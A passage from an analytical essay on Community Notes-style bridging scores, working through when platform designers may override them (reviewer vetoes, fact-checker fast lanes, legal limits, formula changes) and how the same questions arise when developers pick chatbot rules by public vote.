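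The table shows what would happen if she reviewed 1,000 notes that both sides had approved and could veto any of them.

| Odds from joint approval | Reviewer is right | Accurate notes rejected | Inaccurate notes rejected | Chance that a rejected note is accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 to 1 | 80% | 170 | 121 | 58% |
| 5.6 to 1 | 90% | 85 | 136 | 38% |
| 2.2 to 1 | 80% | 138 | 249 | 36% |

In the first row, the veto raises the accuracy of published notes from 85% to 96%, but it removes 170 accurate notes along with 121 inaccurate ones. Whether the veto is justified depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If showing a false note is as bad as hiding a true one, the reviewer must be right more than 85% of the time, because otherwise the raters' joint approval is better evidence than her verdict. If showing a false note is three times as bad, the designer should reject any note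 with less than a 75% chance of being accurate, and a reviewer who is right 80% of the time is accurate enough to justify a veto.

Birdwatch's designers preferred missing good notes to showing bad ones, which favours a veto. The Oversight Board similarly advises Meta, when deciding which countries to leave out, to give more weight to the harm that notes could cause than to the harm they might fail to prevent.

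All these figures depend on the reviewer's errors being independent of the raters' errors. They aren't independent if she reads the same newspaper as the raters and believes the same wrong number. Suppose, in the 2.2-to-1 case, that she catches 80% of ordinary inaccurate notes but none that repeat the shared mistake. A note she calls false is then 67% likely to be accurate, not 36%, because she passes the inaccurate notes that repeat the mistake and still rejects some accurate ones. A designer should therefore choose reviewers who consult sources the raters don't, and should not assume that professional training makes reviewers independent.

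The designer also has to know how often the reviewer is right. A reviewer who judges 36 of 40 test notes correctly looks 90% accurate, but with so few notes, her true rate could plausibly be about 77%. At that rate, a note she calls false would still be 63% likely to be accurate. Someone other than the reviewer must also have established the right answers for the test notes, preferably without knowing how contributors rated them.

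Those who take a bridging score as a definition of consensus can ignore this arithmetic when they publish a list of what people agreed on, because the reviewer has not shown that contributors disagreed. They may still need her review when they decide whether to place the note under a post, where readers will probably take it as information rather than as a survey result.

### Adding an item that the score rejected

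In the same example, a note that lacked both sides' approval had a 37% chance of being accurate. If the 80% reviewer calls such a note accurate, the chance rises to 71%. If the 90% reviewer does, it rises to 84%, almost as high as for a note that both sides approved. A designer who wants only accuracy could therefore publish notes that a very good reviewer calls accurate, with little loss of reliability.

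The European Fact-Checking Standards Network proposed a "fast lane" for certified fact-checkers in a public comment that the Oversight Board reports. The network suggested that Meta could approve their notes automatically, give their votes more weight, or have fact-checkers check one another's notes. Automatic approval would publish notes regardless of their bridging score, and heavier votes would change how the score is calculated. If approval from other fact-checkers were enough to publish a note, a professional panel would replace the public one. The professionals might be more accurate, but they probably share sources and training, so they may also make the same mistakes.

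In the interview with Baxter and colleagues, Keith Coleman names speed as the first weakness of leaving accuracy to company teams or media partners. But studies that the Oversight Board cites put the average delay before a note appears on X at 26 hours in one case and 65.7 hours in another, so a fact-checker who starts promptly may well be faster.

Accuracy is only one possible standard, though. A fact-checker's opinion is poor evidence of whether people on both sides would find a note helpful. A survey of readers would be better.

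Before overruling a result that keeps a note hidden, the designer should check whether raters rejected the note at all. Purnell's figures on seven months of notes imply that only about 13% of human-written notes and 20% of AI-written notes received a verdict. Raters marked about 4% of the human notes and 2% of the AI notes as not helpful. Most notes stayed undecided, many for lack of ratings. When a note lacks ratings, the designer can recruit more raters before turning to a reviewer. Organised voting may also have kept a note hidden, since 5–20% of raters were enough to do this in simulations by Truong and colleagues.

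If bridging defines consensus, X or Meta cannot turn a fact-checker's note into the contributors' consensus, but they could still show it. They would have to label it honestly, for instance as a fact-checker's note that contributors had not agreed on. The ordinary Community Notes label would mislead readers into thinking that people with opposed views had approved the note.

### Applying a legal or rights limit

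X removes notes that break its rules, and Meta (2025) told its Oversight Board that notes are subject to its Community Standards, which apply to everything people post. A note on Meta's platforms must therefore pass the bridging threshold and comply with the Standards. Meta uses automated systems, specialised teams and expert reviewers to check compliance.

This kind of override doesn't depend on how strong the evidence from joint approval is. A note that publishes someone's home address may be accurate, and both sides may find it helpful, but it would still expose that person to harm. Ratings don't show whether the person consented. The case for overriding a result is strongest when both sides are hostile to the same minority, because the people who would object are largely missing from the vote.

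Enforcing a rights limit can also require judging whether a claim is true. Meta removes false claims that are likely to contribute to imminent physical harm or to interfere directly with political processes such as elections, and it consults independent experts to decide which claims qualify. Since the same Standards apply to notes, Meta could presumably remove a dangerous false note that both sides had approved. Meta says it does not want to be an arbiter of truth, but it makes an exception for these high-stakes claims.

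The limit can also operate before anyone votes. Meta uses software to predict which posts break its rules, and it shows these posts less prominently to contributors until a human reviews them. Meta maintains that it "does not decide what gets rated or written", but a post that few contributors see is less likely to get a note. The Oversight Board observes that these may be the posts that most need one. An auditor who counts only the notes that Meta removes at the end will miss this effect. Meta could measure it by leaving a random sample of these posts at their normal rank, if the predicted violations were minor enough for this to be safe.

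Local law is not always a good guide to which limits are justified. The Oversight Board points out that governments have used laws against "fake news" as a pretext to censor journalists and dissidents. Meta has committed to international human rights standards wherever it operates, and those standards may protect a note that is illegal in one country. If the law forces a company to hide such a note, the company should attribute the decision to the law and should not record the note as rejected by raters.

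### Changing the formula after seeing the results

X revised its scoring four times between 28 February and 18 March 2025. One change added a way for notes to earn the label "not helpful": at least three raters on each side must have rated the note, average helpfulness must be 40% or less on each side, and the average of the two sides must be 30% or less. A note with 40% on one side therefore gets the label only if the other side is at 20% or less. X's stated aim was to improve the quality of the proposed notes that contributors see.

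Another change raised the maximum extra delay for doubtful notes from 30 minutes to 180. X had previously calibrated the model to delay no more than 25% of the notes that would eventually settle as helpful, and it raised that limit to 60%. Notes on X often appear and then vanish, so a longer wait may spare readers some bad ones, but it could also delay more of the good ones. Engineers can use data on past notes to work out how many reversals each delay would prevent, but they have to decide for themselves how many helpful notes they are willing to delay to prevent them.

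If bridging is treated as evidence of quality, designers may make these revisions, provided that X tests each one on notes that weren't used to design it. Twitter's early surveys suggested that a formula can look better on the notes used to choose it than on newer ones. Designers can almost always adjust a formula until the known bad notes disappear, but doing so may make the next month's selection worse.

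If the formula defines consensus, each revision changes what counts as consensus. The change is legitimate for future notes, but if X rescored old notes with the new formula and removed some, it could not claim that contributors had changed their minds. Outsiders can check a revision's effect by running both versions on X's published ratings and listing the notes whose status differs. However, as of 2024 X developed the scoring code privately and released it when it deployed an update, so contributors learned of a change only once it took effect.

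### Four difficult rules for an AI system

Developers who choose rules for a chatbot by bridging face the same kinds of override, usually with a less definite standard.

Suppose two opposed groups both support the rule "The assistant should recommend antibiotics for colds, because they shorten the illness". Antibiotics do not work against the viruses that cause colds. If the developer had already named medical accuracy as a standard, the evidential reading permits rejecting the rule. The groups' agreement is weak evidence here, since they probably share a common misconception. On the definitional reading, the rule remains what the groups agreed on, but the developer may refuse to train on it and explain why. It would be better to show the voters the medical evidence and ask them again, since they presumably wanted people to recover faster. The collective dialogues did something similar when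 experts revised the clauses before a final public vote.

In another consultation, 90% of employees and 20% of employers support a rule that the assistant must not help an employer find out whether a job applicant is pregnant. The product of the two rates is 0.18, so the rule fails. The employers' opposition is weak evidence against the rule, because it restricts them and they might oppose it even if it were fair, but that doesn't show that the rule is right. A developer who had already named protection from discrimination as a standard could add the rule on that ground, and where the law already forbids such discrimination, a legal limit supports the rule regardless of its score. On the definitional reading, the developer can adopt the rule as a protection for applicants but cannot present it as common ground. Someone who holds the stronger form has more trouble, because the group that the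 rule restricts can veto it. They could exclude certain rights from the vote beforehand, but would then need an argument for those rights that does not come from bridging.

A third developer finds that a rule ranks first when Polis divides the public into two groups and third when it divides them into three. This is a fault in the measurement, and neither reading allows the developer to pick whichever grouping gives the preferred answer. On the evidential reading, the developer can ask a new sample of people whether they accept each competing rule, then keep the grouping that better predicts their answers. This test should ideally cover many rules, since one success could be luck. On the definitional reading, a new sample cannot settle which grouping is correct. If the developer did not fix the grouping before the vote, the honest course is to publish both rankings and treat the rule's place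 as undecided.

Finally, both groups might support a rule that the assistant report users who mention depression to their employers, in a country whose privacy law forbids it. The developer must not implement the rule, however high its score. But deleting the statement from the published results would conceal a finding that legislators and patients' groups might want to know. The developer could have avoided some of this conflict by telling participants at the start which questions the law had already settled.

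### Whether the evidential reading gives designers too much power

Critics may object that if a score is only evidence, the people who run the system can always claim to know better. They could accept the bridging results they like and dismiss the rest as false positives.

Under the evidential reading, a designer may overrule the score only with better evidence about a standard named beforehand. In the reviewer example, a reviewer who was right 80% of the time was not accurate enough to justify rejecting notes that were 85% likely to be accurate, unless the designer had decided that showing a false note was worse than hiding a true one. A person's strong conviction counts only if their record shows that such convictions tend to be right.

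Designers must choose the standard for overruling a result before they see the result, because almost any item fails some test. Suppose a designer can choose among five standards afterward, and a good note has a 20% chance of failing each one by accident. If these failures are independent, 67% of good notes will fail at least one, giving the designer a pretext to reject them. Naming one standard in advance lowers that share to 20%.

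Sometimes nobody can name a standard for judging a rule apart from people's preferences. Whether a chatbot should use first names, for example, depends only on what people prefer, so a designer who dislikes the winning rule has no better evidence to set against it. On the evidential reading, the designer then has no grounds for overruling the result. The designer can still refuse the rule, as a company may refuse what its customers want, but would be acting as the product's owner rather than correcting a mistake. If the standard is public acceptance, the designer can look for better evidence of it, such as a larger and more representative vote.

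This answer leaves designers considerable power, because they usually choose the standard. A company could name "brand safety" in advance and reject every statement that criticised it without breaking the rule. Requiring the company to publish the standard, the evidence and the reviewer's record for each override would let outsiders object, but it would not stop a company willing to put up with the criticism. A court or an elected council could choose the standard for a public body.

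### Whether the definitional reading locks in mistakes

The opposite worry, that people who treat the score as the consensus cannot correct it when it is wrong, applies mainly to the stronger form of this reading. Under the weaker form, a council can decline to follow a published consensus, and voters can reach a different one next year. A later vote can also replace a rule under the stronger form, but nobody can say that the old rule was a mistake while it was in force, however much damage it did.

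Its defenders can answer that democracies accept something similar, since a foolish law remains valid until the legislature repeals it. They can add that the alternative lets someone decide what counts as a mistake, and that this person will sometimes be wrong. The 80% reviewer with a veto removed more accurate notes than inaccurate ones. A company that can remove notes on its own judgment is also easier for a government to pressure than one that has credibly given up that power.

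These replies are better suited to rules about manners or tone than to factual claims. People who chose a formal chatbot and later prefer a casual one have lost little, and they can change the rule at the next vote. With a factual note, decisive evidence may arrive after the vote, when few raters are still paying attention. Meta locks notes after two weeks, which protects an accurate note from a later campaign to vote it down, though the Oversight Board worries that attackers could still remove a note before then. But the lock also protects an error if the report a note relied on is retracted in the third week.

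Designers could write the grounds for reopening a result into the procedure before anyone votes. A note could be reopened if its main source is retracted or corrected, which a clerk could confirm without judging the note as a whole. A chatbot rule could be reopened on a fixed date, or if testing shows that the trained model behaves in a way most voters did not expect. Reopening would then be part of the terms that participants accepted, so even the stronger form of the definitional reading could allow it. On the evidential reading, the new ratings would reflect what people had learned since the original result.
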